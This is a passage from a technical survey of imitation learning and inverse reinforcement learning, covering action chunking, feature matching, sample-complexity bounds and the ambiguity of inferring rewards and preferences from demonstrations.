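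The study also tested compounding error directly on a furniture-assembly task. With 100 demonstrations from the scripted expert without memory, executing four actions at a time worked best, so compounding error seemed to matter when data were scarce. The best number of actions to execute at a time changed only slightly between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations. Three rounds of expert corrections, collected from the policies' failures, also had little effect on that number.

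Giving the policy a longer history had a much larger effect. With 16 to 20 frames instead of two, policies trained on 200 human demonstrations did best when they executed only one or two actions at a time. On a real task of pouring a single pill from a bottle, a policy with eight frames and two-action chunks succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with 75% for a policy with two frames and eight-action chunks. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the difference could be due to chance, but the simulated tasks showed the same pattern.

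These results weaken the case for treating the theorem about chunking as the general explanation, but they don't refute the theorem, which covers deterministic experts who don't need memory. The study suggests that the result on the tool-hanging task may reflect its small dataset. Another possibility is that its expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, and deleting the failures made the remaining demonstrations look as though they depended on memory.

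Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* They trained policies on 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. The demonstrator's current action was easiest to predict from the camera image from ten steps earlier, which suggests that human reactions are delayed. A policy that chose one action at a time from an old observation did at least as well as action chunking, so the robot didn't need to commit to a whole sequence of actions.

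Lazzati and colleagues still find that chunking reduces compounding error, but using old observations often provides the same benefit. They also find that chunking has an effect like averaging over several models, because a chunking policy learns to predict actions from observations of many ages. Choosing among those ages at random performed as well as chunking in every setting they tried. Reducing compounding error is therefore one of several reasons chunking works, and it probably matters most when there are few demonstrations and the expert doesn't rely on memory.

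### Flat results on a continuous task

The simulated walker in the experiments by Foster and colleagues also had continuous actions, yet its performance gap stayed roughly flat between 50 and 500 steps. If its errors had grown by 5% a step, they would have become more than three billion times larger over the extra 450 steps, unless the walker had first lost all its reward. The flat curve is strong evidence against such growth in that experiment.

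The lower bound allows this, because it establishes only that some systems in a family are hard, not that every continuous task is. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove an upper bound for a learner whose own policy keeps the system exponentially stable. The gap is then at most

C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ)

times the total action error on the expert's states. Here ρ is the fraction of a disturbance that remains after each step, C allows for an initial increase, and L again limits how sharply the policy reacts.

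With C = 1, L = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the multiplier is 30 for any horizon. If the average action error is 0.001 per step, the learner loses at most 3 points over 100 steps and 30 over 1,000, or at most 3% of the available reward in both cases. Foster and colleagues capped the expert's average total at 1, and on that scale a stable learner's gap would look flat even though its total loss grew with H.

The walker may have stayed stable in this way, or the expert's recordings may have included enough small deviations to teach the learner how to recover. The flat curve is consistent with both explanations. It also doesn't show that another robot would behave the same way, since squared error on held-out recordings can be low whether or not it does.

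## Performance guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning

IRL relies on assumptions about the reward and the dynamics, rather than about the expert's policy as behaviour cloning does. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the classic guarantee, which holds even if the algorithm never finds the true reward.

### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of k known features. Each feature is a number between 0 and 1 that describes one aspect of a state, such as whether a car is in the right-hand lane. The learner does not know the weights. They can be negative, but their absolute values add up to at most 1.

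With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, each feature's discounted total over a run lies between 0 and 100. Let μ₁(π) be the average total of the first feature when the car follows policy π, and so on for the others. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the expected total reward is the same weighted sum of these averages:

J(π) = w₁μ₁(π) + … + w_kμ_k(π).

Suppose the driver's totals are 95 for staying on the road, 60 for the right-hand lane and 2 for being too close to another car, while the learner's are 93, 61 and 3. The totals differ by 2, 1 and 1. The absolute values of the reward weights add up to at most 1, so the performance gap is at most 2 points for every allowed reward. The learner therefore doesn't need to know the true reward. Abbeel and Ng use the Euclidean distance between the two lists of totals, which gives a slightly looser bound of about 2.4 points.

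Their algorithm finds a policy with matching totals as follows:

1. Average the feature totals over the recorded drives.
2. Start with any policy and compute its totals, for example by simulation.
3. Find the weights for which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
4. If that margin is below a chosen tolerance, stop.
5. Otherwise, find the best policy for the reward with those weights, add it to the list and return to step 3.

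When the algorithm stops, some mixture of the policies on the list has nearly the same totals as the expert. To follow the mixture, the learner picks one of these policies at random before each run and follows it to the end. If one policy always keeps right and another never does, a 60/40 mixture matches the driver's right-lane total of 60, even though no single run resembles the driver's.

The recordings only need to contain states, because the features don't depend on how the driver steered. The driver doesn't have to be optimal either.

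### How many demonstrations are enough

The recorded totals are averages over n independent drives, so they contain sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded numbers is likely to be from its expected value. For one feature, the chance of an error larger than a is at most

2e^(−2na²(1 − γ)²).

The chance that at least one of k features has such an error is at most k times this. Setting that equal to δ and solving for n gives log(2k/δ)/(2a²(1 − γ)²). If no feature's error exceeds ε/√k, the Euclidean distance between the recorded and true totals is at most ε, where ε is now an error in feature totals rather than a rate of wrong actions. Substituting a = ε/√k gives

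n = k · log(2k/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ)²).

For k = 10, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, this is about 3,000 demonstrations for an error of 10 and 300,000 for an error of 1.

That count covers only the sampling error. The paper's theorem requires 2k · log(2k/δ)/(ε²(1 − γ)²) demonstrations for a performance gap of ε, four times as many, because it reserves half of ε for the algorithm's imperfect matching. Halving the permitted sampling error quadruples the number of demonstrations needed.

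| k = 10, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 | ε = 10 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error of at most ε | 2,996 | 299,574 |
| Performance gap of at most ε (Abbeel and Ng) | 11,983 | 1,198,293 |
| Performance gap of at most ε, minimising the largest mismatch | 1,199 | 119,830 |

The last row replaces the Euclidean distance with the largest mismatch in any one feature. If every recorded total is within ε/2 of its true value, the expert's own policy differs from the recordings by at most ε/2 in any feature. The learner's best match is at least as close to the recordings, so its totals are within ε of the expert's true totals. This removes the factor of k and leaves only log(2k/δ), so the data needed grows slowly with the number of features. Going from 10 features to 1,000 raises the count for a gap of 10 from 1,199 to 2,120.

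Whichever distance the learner uses, ten times more accuracy requires a hundred times more data, whereas the behaviour-cloning bound for a deterministic expert requires only ten times more. IRL's advantage is that a short list of features can replace a very large policy class. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells with four actions, where the reward depended only on which of 64 regions the agent was in. A lookup table for this grid has a log|Π| of about 22,700. With γ = 0.99 and long recordings, the cloning bound requires about 1.8 million demonstrations for a gap of 10 points, compared with about 100,000 for feature matching. For gaps below about half a point, cloning requires fewer demonstrations.

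In the grid experiment, the algorithm needed only a few demonstrations to come close to the expert's performance, far fewer than the methods that copied actions directly. Abbeel and Ng also tried their algorithm in a driving simulator with 15 features and a two-minute demonstration of each of five driving styles. They judged that it reproduced every style, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible.

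In that aggressive style, however, the demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learned policy only 32%. If the true reward had been one point per step in the middle lane, the learned policy would have scored about 15 points lower out of a possible 100. The theorem doesn't cover this policy, because it came from a single demonstration and the researchers picked it from the list by inspection instead of using the mixture.

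### Missing features, large weights and wrong simulators

Suppose the true reward also deducts 0.2 points for every step spent too close to a cyclist, but none of the features describes cyclists. A learner can match every listed total exactly and still drive too close to cyclists at every step. If the driver never does, the learner's discounted reward is 20 points lower than the driver's.

In general, if the omitted part of the reward varies by at most c points per step, it adds at most c/(1 − γ) to the gap. Abbeel and Ng call this graceful degradation and describe it as being of the same order as the largest omitted amount, but their notation leaves out the factor 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here. More demonstrations don't reduce this part of the gap, because the algorithm never uses the recorded distances to cyclists.

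Giving every state its own feature lets a weighted sum of features express any reward that depends only on the state, but the weights may then exceed the limit that the guarantee assumes. A reward of one point in each of 1,000 states needs weights that add up to 1,000, and the guaranteed gap grows in proportion to that total. With a long list of features, the guaranteed gap stays small only if the true reward puts little total weight on them.

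The learner's totals must also be correct. The expert's totals come from real drives, while the learner's usually come from a simulator. If the simulator overestimates the road's grip, a policy may have a collision total of 2 in simulation but 10 on the road, which increases the gap by as much as 8 points.

Finally, the algorithm needs a solver that finds a nearly optimal policy for each new reward, which means solving a complete planning problem in every round. For k = 10 and a tolerance of 10, the theorem's limit on the number of rounds is on the order of 4,600. The driving experiments used 30.

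### What knowing the dynamics gains

Without knowledge of the dynamics, the best achievable worst-case gap for a lookup table with a separate entry for each step is of order |S|H²/n. A learner that knows the dynamics can try to visit each state at each step as often as the expert does. If it uses the recorded frequencies as its target, the gap is of order H√(|S|/n), which grows linearly with H but shrinks more slowly with n.

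The MIMIC-MD algorithm uses the same recordings to build a more accurate target. The recordings contain the driver's action in every recorded state, and the algorithm is also given how the car responds, so it can calculate exactly how often the driver reaches each state through drives that stay within recorded states. It has to estimate visit frequencies only for drives that have passed through an unrecorded state, and by step t these make up at most about |S|t/n of all drives.

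Sampling error is smaller when it affects only a small share of drives. Ignoring constants, it falls from √(|S|/n) to

√(|S|/n) · √(|S|t/n) = |S|√t/n.

With 1,000 states and a million drives, the error at step 100 is about 0.01, compared with 0.03 for the recorded frequencies and 0.1 for behaviour cloning. Summing the errors over the run gives a gap of order |S|H^(3/2)/n, so doubling the horizon multiplies the gap by 2.8 instead of 4.

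Rajaraman and colleagues (2021) show that MIMIC-MD runs in polynomial time and that no algorithm can improve on H^(3/2) in general. Their lower bound holds even with three states, but it doesn't include the number of states, |S|, so the best dependence on |S| remains unknown.

A road with a fork illustrates the main idea of the lower bound. At each step, the car has about a 1/n chance of reaching the fork, where the driver turns left or right according to an arbitrary rule for that step. The car then earns a point at every remaining step if it took one branch, and nothing if it took the other. After n recordings, about 37% of the steps have no recorded turn.

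Each missing turn changes the driver's chance of being on the rewarded branch by about 1/n. Because the turns are unrelated, their effects partly cancel, so after t steps the total uncertainty is of order √t/n instead of t/n. Summing this over H steps gives H^(3/2)/n. The learner can't identify the rewarded branch, so it can't choose that branch every time.

This example becomes easier if the learner knows that the driver is optimal. The driver must then always turn towards the better branch, so one recorded turn reveals which branch that is. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the gap on this problem falls to order H/n, up to logarithmic factors. For problems with three states and a reward only at the last step, they obtain 1/n, with H appearing only in logarithms. Knowing that the driver is optimal doesn't help unless the learner also knows the dynamics.

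### Adversarial methods and moment matching

Feature matching can also use rewards that aren't weighted sums. The designer chooses a class of possible rewards, 𝓡, and the learner looks for the policy that solves

min over π, max over r in 𝓡, of J(expert, r) − J(π, r).

The maximum is reached at the reward for which the learner does worst compared with the expert. If the gap is small for that reward, it is also small for the true reward, provided that 𝓡 contains the true reward. This condition replaces the assumption of known features and bounded weights.

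Adversarial imitation learning, such as generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016), implements this game in practice by deriving the reward from a classifier that distinguishes the expert's runs from the learner's. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* points out that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm already had this structure, because its weights separate the expert from every policy found so far.

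Swamy and colleagues (2021) describe such methods as moment matching, where a moment is the average of some function over runs. With reward moments, the performance gap is the sum of the mismatches at each step. If the average mismatch is at most 0.05 for every reward in the class, the learner loses at most 5 points over 100 steps. The errors don't compound because the method measures the mismatch on the learner's own runs.

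The learner still has to estimate the expert's average for every reward in 𝓡 at once. Suppose 𝓡 contains a million rewards, each with totals between 0 and 100, and δ = 0.05. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 3,500 demonstrations guarantee a gap of at most 10 points, and about 350,000 guarantee a gap of at most 1. Behaviour cloning with a million deterministic policies needed about 1,400 and 14,000 for the same guarantees. Moment matching therefore needs fewer demonstrations only when the reward class is much simpler than the policy class, or when it uses the dynamics as well as MIMIC-MD does. Rajaraman and colleagues show that MIMIC-MD solves the same minimax problem as GAIL, but with better estimates of the expert's averages.

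A reward class can also be too rich. If 𝓡 contains a reward that gives one point for being exactly at a recorded position, the recorded drives earn the maximum score. A new drive by the same driver earns almost nothing, because it passes through almost none of those exact positions. The game then penalises the learner for failing to reproduce incidental details of the recordings.

### Learners that cannot match the expert

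These guarantees assume that the solver can find a nearly optimal policy, but real learners may be unable to represent the expert's behaviour. For example, a robot may have weaker joints than its human demonstrator. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of demonstrations isn't the main obstacle in such cases.

If the learner knows the dynamics, it can compare every pair of policies in Π and choose the one whose visits to states and actions look most like the expert's. The resulting gap is at most

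3D/(1 − γ) + a term of order √(log(|Π|/δ)/n)/(1 − γ),

where D is the smallest distance between the expert's visit frequencies and those of any policy in Π. With γ = 0.99 and D = 0.01, misspecification adds at most 3 points. But comparing every pair is impractical for neural networks, as it was for the ρ-estimator.

Without further assumptions, no efficient algorithm exists. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a lower bound under which the required number of queries can grow as 2^H, even if the learner can query the value of taking any action and then following the expert. The difficulty is exploration, because a reward may lie at the end of only one of exponentially many routes.

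Some IRL algorithms reduce this search by starting practice runs from states in the expert's recordings. The learner practises the last part of the task first and then works backwards. This is safe if the learner can copy the expert, but otherwise it may practise in states that it can never reach. For instance, a robot might learn to land a backflip when started in mid-air, without being strong enough to jump that high.

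Espinosa-Dice and colleagues replace realizability with a condition called reward-agnostic policy completeness. For a given policy in Π and reward in 𝓡, the shortfall is how much more the best possible actions would improve on that policy than the best policy in Π would, averaged over the expert's states. The completeness error, ε_Π, is the largest shortfall over all policies in Π and rewards in 𝓡. It can be zero even if Π doesn't contain the expert. For example, a learner that can't follow the expert driver's line through a hairpin has no shortfall there if it can take another line that is equally good under every reward in 𝓡.

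With unlimited expert data, they bound the gap by

Hε_Π + H²ε_opt + H√(log|𝓡|/m),

where ε_opt is the solver's error and m is the number of rounds of the algorithm. More computation reduces the last two terms. A separate analysis covers limited demonstrations, so m shouldn't be mistaken for a number of recordings.

The effect of misspecification is linear in H only if ε_Π stays constant as H grows. Suppose the learner can't take hairpins at all, the driver is at a hairpin in 0.1% of steps, and failing there loses most of the 100 points available in a run with H = 100. The average shortfall ε_Π can then be as large as 0.1, which makes Hε_Π 10 points, the same as the classical bound εH² for an error rate ε of 0.1%. The condition rules out compounding error by assuming that the learner always has an alternative that loses little reward.

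Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also recommend starting some practice runs from states the best policy in Π would visit. Nobody knows that policy in advance, but mediocre demonstrations from the same type of robot may cover many of its states. In simulated mazes where the learner couldn't reach part of the expert's route, this worked better than starting only from the expert's states.

### Representing values instead of policies

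A learner may also be unable to represent the expert because the expert's choices depend on irrelevant details. Suppose a driver chooses between two equally good lanes according to which song is on the radio. A policy class that contains this driver's policy must include policies that depend on the song. The expert's value function, which gives the expected reward of each action if the expert takes over afterwards, is the same for both lanes, so it can be represented without reference to the song.

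*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* proposes an algorithm, OVI, that needs only a class of value functions, 𝓠, containing the expert's. In each state the learner reaches, OVI compares the expert's action with the learner's by subtracting the value of the learner's action from the value of the expert's. If both values come from the expert's value function, the sum of these differences over a run, averaged over runs, exactly equals the performance gap. Since that function is unknown, OVI uses the function in 𝓠 that makes this average largest, which turns the problem into another minimax game.

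OVI needs to act in the environment and query the expert for actions in the states it reaches, but it doesn't need a known model of the dynamics. It trains the policy for the first step, uses that policy to reach the states at the second step, and continues to the end of the run.

The paper shows why the expert has to be available. Even if 𝓠 contains only two candidates and each run has two steps, an offline learner may need on the order of |S|/ε demonstrations to reach a gap of ε. A learner that matches values can choose an equally good action that the expert didn't take, which may lead to a state that appears in no demonstration.

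Knowing the reward isn't enough either. Suppose a delivery run starts at one of 1,000 junctions, each with one road to a depot where the car earns a point. The learner knows the reward but not which roads lead to the depot. It has to learn the right road separately for each junction, which takes on the order of 10,000 runs for a gap of 0.1, even if it can ask the driver. The value function includes this information because it gives the right road a higher value.

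OVI has a very large upper bound on the number of queries it needs. If a run can earn at most one point, the bound for a gap of ε is of order H⁵ · log|𝓠|/ε⁴, up to other logarithmic factors. For 100 steps and a gap of 0.1, H⁵/ε⁴ alone is 10¹⁴. A variant reduces this factor to H³/ε², or 10⁸, though the number of practice runs stays close to the original bound.

In experiments on four simple control tasks, however, OVI performed well after ten rounds of expert labels. The expert was a network with 64 units per layer, and the learners had between 2 and 64. Behaviour cloning and DAgger did well with 64 units per layer but got worse with fewer, while OVI still performed well with two. These experiments used a simplified version of OVI with one policy for all steps, so they support the idea behind the theorem but don't test its bound.

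### Fast rates with entropy regularization

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) obtains a rate of 1/n for IRL by adding a bonus for randomness. The learner maximises its total reward plus β times the entropy of its actions, a measure of how unpredictable they are. For any β above zero, each reward then has exactly one best policy, which gives better actions a higher probability without ruling out the others.

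The analysis assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that the learner can plan with the dynamics. The algorithm searches for the weights that minimize the gap between the best achievable score and the expert's score. If the limit on the weights isn't binding, the resulting policy's feature totals equal the recorded ones, as in Abbeel and Ng's method.

The faster rate comes from the shape of the loss. Sampling error shifts the recorded totals by about 1/√n, which shifts the estimated weights by a similar amount. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the distance from the minimum, so the excess loss is of order 1/n. The faster rate requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction, so any change in the weights must change the best policy. The main theorem also requires a minimum number of demonstrations, which increases as the curvature gets weaker.

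The excess loss, divided by β, equals the excess Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is the average, over the expert's runs, of the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's probability of the run to the learner's. If the dynamics and starting state are fixed and some allowed reward explains the expert exactly, the average KL divergence approaches d/(2n) as n grows. With 10 features and 1,000 drives, d/(2n) is 0.005.

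The guarantee for reward improves more slowly than the one for KL divergence, because the performance gap is at most R times the square root of half the KL divergence. For R = 100, this bound is 5 points after 1,000 drives and 0.5 points after 100,000, so ten times more accuracy takes a hundred times more data. The expert in this model acts at random, and the earlier examples with the traffic island showed why a random expert's reward is hard to match quickly. The new theorem therefore doesn't remove the 1/ε² from Abbeel and Ng's count.

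The KL bound also covers experts whom no allowed reward explains. The learner's divergence from the expert is then at most that of the best policy in the class plus a term of order 1/n. A deterministic driver is always such an expert. Suppose there are two actions, and the largest allowed weights make the right action better by 5β at every step. The best policy still takes the wrong action 0.67% of the time, so it makes at least one mistake in 49% of 100-step drives, however many recordings are available. A smaller β reduces these mistakes but, with everything else fixed, also weakens the theorem's bounds.

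The curvature condition fails if some changes in the weights don't affect the best policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour can still apply their analysis to the combinations of weights that do affect the best policy, so a learner can imitate the expert well even when the recordings fit many different rewards.

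## Guarantees on the reward that inverse reinforcement learning recovers

A learner that matches the expert's feature totals can perform about as well as the expert without identifying the expert's reward. The reward matters when someone wants to know what the expert was trying to achieve or to have the learner act sensibly after conditions change. Guarantees on the reward are harder to obtain because even unlimited demonstrations are usually consistent with many rewards.

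### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

A constant reward, such as zero, makes every policy optimal, so it passes any test that only checks whether the driver's behaviour is optimal under that reward.

More informative rewards can also be wrong and still pass. For example, we can deduct 10 points from the driver's true reward for every action that leads onto a certain bridge, and add 10 points for being on the bridge. A car that drives onto the bridge loses 10 points and gets them back at the next step, so the best policy stays the same. This kind of change is called potential shaping.

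Metelli and colleagues, who limit rewards to between −1 and 1 per step, use a formula that describes every member of the feasible reward set, meaning every reward that makes the expert's behaviour optimal. For state s, action a and step h, the reward must have the form

r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − (average of V_{h+1} over the next state) − (penalty if the expert never takes a in s at step h).

V can be any function of the state and step that is zero after the last step and keeps the reward within its limits. The first two terms are the shaping. The penalty can be any non-negative number, because watching an optimal driver turn left shows that turning right is no better, but not how much worse it is. Setting every penalty to zero makes all actions equally good, which gives the constant reward and its shaped versions.

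### Estimating the feasible reward set

Since recordings can't single out one reward, Metelli and colleagues ask how much data a learner needs to estimate the whole set of feasible rewards. They call an estimate accurate to ε if every reward in the true set is within ε of some reward in the estimated set, at every state, action and step, and every reward in the estimated set is likewise within ε of some reward in the true set. Here ε is an error in the reward, not a rate of wrong actions. The first condition stops a learner from returning only the zero reward, which is always feasible, and the second stops it from returning every possible reward.

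They prove that, in the worst case, any method that achieves this accuracy with probability at least 1 − δ needs a number of samples of order

H³|S||A|(log(1/δ) + |S|) / ε²,

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. A simple method that samples every combination of state, action and step equally often matches this bound up to logarithmic factors.

The learner has to know where each of the H|S||A| combinations of step, state and action leads. An error in the next-state probabilities can affect the reward for up to H remaining steps, so the probabilities must be accurate to about ε/H, which takes on the order of H²/ε² samples for each combination. The extra factor of |S| arises because the estimate must work for every possible reward at once, which requires the whole distribution over next states instead of a single average. If the dynamics are the same at every step,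 the learner can pool its samples across steps, and the factor of H³ in the total becomes H².

Metelli and colleagues also give the constants in their lower bound. With 1,000 states, 3 actions, 100 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 59 billion samples, or 1.2 billion if the dynamics don't change from step to step.

These samples are queries to a simulator and the expert, not recorded drives, so the learner can find out what happens if the car turns right at a junction where the driver always turns left. Recorded drives never show that turn, so even 590 million recordings of 100 steps each, or 59 billion steps in total, couldn't replace the queries. Metelli and colleagues prove the main bound for a learner that already knows the expert's policy, so even a learner with that knowledge needs samples to learn the dynamics.

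Restricting the set to more natural rewards can make the set harder to estimate. Suppose a driver takes the left road, which leads to the harbour 51% of the time and to the station 49% of the time, while the right road leads to each equally often. If the reward depends only on where the car ends up, the driver must value the harbour at least as much as the station. A learner that estimates the harbour's share at 49% instead of 51% concludes that the driver values the station at least as much as the harbour. If the true reward is 1 for the harbour and −1 for the station, the closest reward in the estimated set is zero for both.

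Without the restriction, a bonus of 0.02 for turning left would be enough to explain the driver's choice, so the estimated set would change very little. Metelli and colleagues find the same sensitivity both when the reward must be the same at every step and when the expert's action must beat the others by a minimum margin.

### A locked exit

Suppose a car park has two exits, A and B, and the barrier at B is down during every demonstration, so the driver always leaves by A. One reward that fits the demonstrations gives one point for leaving by A and none for leaving by B. Another gives one point for A and two for B, since a driver who prefers B still has to use A when the barrier is down. Both rewards fit equally well, however many such demonstrations are recorded.

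While the barrier is down, a learner using either reward leaves by A and performs as well as the driver. Once the barrier is up, a learner using the first reward still leaves by A, but one using the second leaves by B. Whichever exit the learner chooses, it loses a point if the true reward favours the other exit.

Estimating the feasible reward set more accurately doesn't help tell the two rewards apart, because even a perfect estimate contains both (halved, to stay within Metelli and colleagues' limits). More queries with the barrier down don't help either. Even if the simulator placed the car just outside exit B, the driver's next action wouldn't show how much the driver would have liked to get there.

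A rule for choosing among the feasible rewards, such as taking the one under which the expert beats other policies by the largest margin, can't determine whether the driver secretly prefers B. The data are the same in both cases, so the rule selects the same reward, which must be wrong in one of them. Metelli and colleagues list as an open question how a guarantee on the whole feasible set relates to a guarantee on the reward that a particular rule selects.

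### Large state spaces and reward compatibility

The bound on estimating the feasible reward set contains |S|², which makes it too large to be useful for a real road with millions of possible states. Reinforcement learning often avoids this problem by assuming that rewards and dynamics are weighted sums of a few known features. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) shows that even under this assumption, a learner that doesn't already know the expert's policy must, in the worst case, query the expert at least once for every state to estimate the set.

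The proof uses a problem with one step and one feature. For example, suppose a driver's only decision is whether to switch on the headlights. Having them on earns θ points in every state, having them off earns nothing, and θ is between −1 and 1. If the driver switches them on in every state, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If the driver leaves them off in just one state, θ must be zero, because a positive θ would make that choice a mistake and a negative θ would make the other choices mistakes. With a million states, a learner that has seen the headlights on in all but one still can't determine which of these two sets of θ values is correct.

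The difficulty comes from treating every reward outside the feasible set as equally wrong. If the states are equally likely and θ = 1, a driver who leaves the headlights off in one state out of a million loses only a millionth of a point on average, so that reward explains the driver's behaviour almost perfectly even though it isn't in the set.

Lazzati and colleagues therefore measure how well a reward r fits. Its non-compatibility is

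(best possible total under r) − (expert's total under r).

The non-compatibility of a reward r is zero if r is in the feasible set, and it grows with the size of the mistakes the expert makes according to r. The algorithm takes one candidate reward at a time and tests whether its non-compatibility is below a chosen threshold, instead of listing all feasible rewards.

The algorithm estimates the expert's total by averaging the candidate reward over recorded demonstrations. To estimate the best possible total, it first explores the environment without a reward, learning enough about the dynamics to plan for whatever reward it receives later. If each step can earn between 0 and 1, the number of demonstrations that is enough is

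2H² · log(4N/δ) / ε²,

where N is the number of candidate rewards and ε is now the permitted error in non-compatibility. For H = 100, ε = 10 and δ = 0.05, this is 877 demonstrations for one candidate and 2,258 for a thousand. The exploration is more expensive. For problems with d features, the general bounds are of order H³d/ε² demonstrations and H⁵d²/ε² practice runs, apart from logarithms. With d = 10, that is roughly 100,000 demonstrations and 10 billion practice runs. Neither number depends on how many states there are.

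This solves the problem of scale but doesn't remove the ambiguity. Both rewards for the locked exit have a non-compatibility of zero, so the algorithm accepts both, as well as a constant reward. A threshold above zero lets in more rewards. Dividing a reward by 100 also divides its non-compatibility by 100, so any reward of at most 0.01 per step passes a threshold of 1 on a 100-step drive, whatever the driver does. The threshold is therefore informative only if the candidate rewards are on a comparable scale.

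Without exploring, a learner can't always determine the driver's non-compatibility with a candidate reward, even from infinite recordings. Suppose nobody in the recordings ever took a certain side road. The non-compatibility is zero if that road leads to the same place as the main road, but one if it leads somewhere that earns an extra point under the candidate reward. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no amount of recordings can distinguish such cases, so with offline data they compute the best and worst values of non-compatibility consistent with the recordings.

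### What the expert's choices reveal

The feasible reward set assumes an optimal expert. Other assumptions about how the expert chooses give different sets of rewards from the same recordings.

| Assumption about the expert | What the expert's behaviour reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | The chosen action is at least as good as the others | How much better it is |
| Noisily rational, with known randomness | How much better one action is than another, including later consequences | One number for every state |
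| Loses between L and U points in total | The total size of the mistakes | Which actions were mistakes |

A noisily rational expert takes better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to e^(Q/λ). Q is the value of an action, including its later consequences, and the temperature λ measures how random the expert's choices are. If a driver choosing between two roads takes the ring road 73% of the time, its Q must be about λ higher than the other road's. This rules out a constant reward, which would make the driver choose each road half the time.

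Shaping remains possible. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, show that the rewards compatible with a noisily rational expert are exactly

f(s) + λ log π(a|s) − γ(average of f over the next state),

where π is the expert's policy, γ is the discount factor and f assigns an essentially arbitrary number to each state. With 1,000 states and 3 actions, a reward consists of 3,000 numbers. The action probabilities determine 2,000 of them, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. The other 1,000 are free.

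Belomestny and colleagues use a least-squares rule to select one reward from this family, and they stress that this doesn't remove the ambiguity. Their method estimates the expert's policy from a recorded sequence of states and actions, much as behaviour cloning does, and then calculates the reward from that estimate. It therefore doesn't need to query the expert, and the recording can be one long run instead of many independent ones. The guarantee applies to the error relative to the selected reward, averaged over the states and actions that occur when the expert acts.

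The third assumption lets the expert make mistakes without specifying how they arise. If someone knows that a driver loses between 5 and 10 points per run compared with the best possible driving, the candidate rewards are those under which the driver's loss falls in that range. A lower limit above zero excludes the constant reward, since no one can lose anything under it. Lazzati and colleagues extend their algorithm to this case with the same bounds on the amount of data needed, which don't depend on the two limits. But the recordings alone can't provide the limits, so someone has to supply them.

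### Preferences and planning errors

If nobody knows how rational the expert is, behaviour alone places no restriction on the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent a person as a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns a reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return that behaviour.

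Suppose a driver brakes late before every bend. The driver may enjoy braking late and plan well, may want a smooth ride but misjudge distances, or may hate braking late but reliably do the opposite of what would be best. All three explanations predict the same recordings, but a learner designed to help the driver should behave differently depending on which is true.

Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to note that, if any reward is possible, every policy a learner could choose does badly under some reward. Under that reward, the policy's loss is at least half of the largest loss that any policy could suffer under any reward.

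A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, but this favours the wrong ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Three uninformative explanations come close to that minimum:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner always returns the observed behaviour.
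- Each observed action earns one point, and the planner takes whichever action earns the most immediately.
- Each observed action costs one point, and the planner takes whichever action earns the least immediately.

A realistic account of a person's goals and biases takes a longer program than the simplest accounts that fit the same behaviour. Reversing both the reward and the planner in the realistic account gives another account that fits the behaviour equally well and is about as long. A preference for shorter programs therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

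The argument about simplicity is less formal than the argument about planners. Program length depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the realistic explanation could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this won't happen in any reasonable language, but "reasonable" has no accepted definition.

They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that the learner can't get from observation. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

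Most researchers who respond to this conclusion accept it and try to supply the missing assumptions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two approaches. The first is to add known biases to the model by hand. Evans and colleagues did this when they inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. This approach works only for biases that someone has thought to include. The second is to learn the planner from data, which requires either behaviour for which the reward is already known or an assumption that people are close to noisily rational.

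A third response is to treat apparent mistakes as the best use of limited time and attention. A driver who doesn't compare every possible route may be saving effort. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this approach very hard to apply, and they object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

### Small errors in the model of the expert

Skalse and Abate found that very mild misspecification of the model of the expert can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. They give exact conditions for how far the expert's behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the error exceeds a chosen limit. They also analyse models of the right type with slightly wrong parameters.

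A small change in behaviour can reverse the preference that the learner infers. Suppose a noisily rational driver has a temperature of 50 points and a left turn is worth one point more than a right turn. The model predicts that the driver will turn left 50.5% of the time. If a slight habit of turning right lowers this by one percentage point, to 49.5%, the learner infers that right is worth one point more than left. A learner that maximises this reward will turn right every time, losing a point at each junction.

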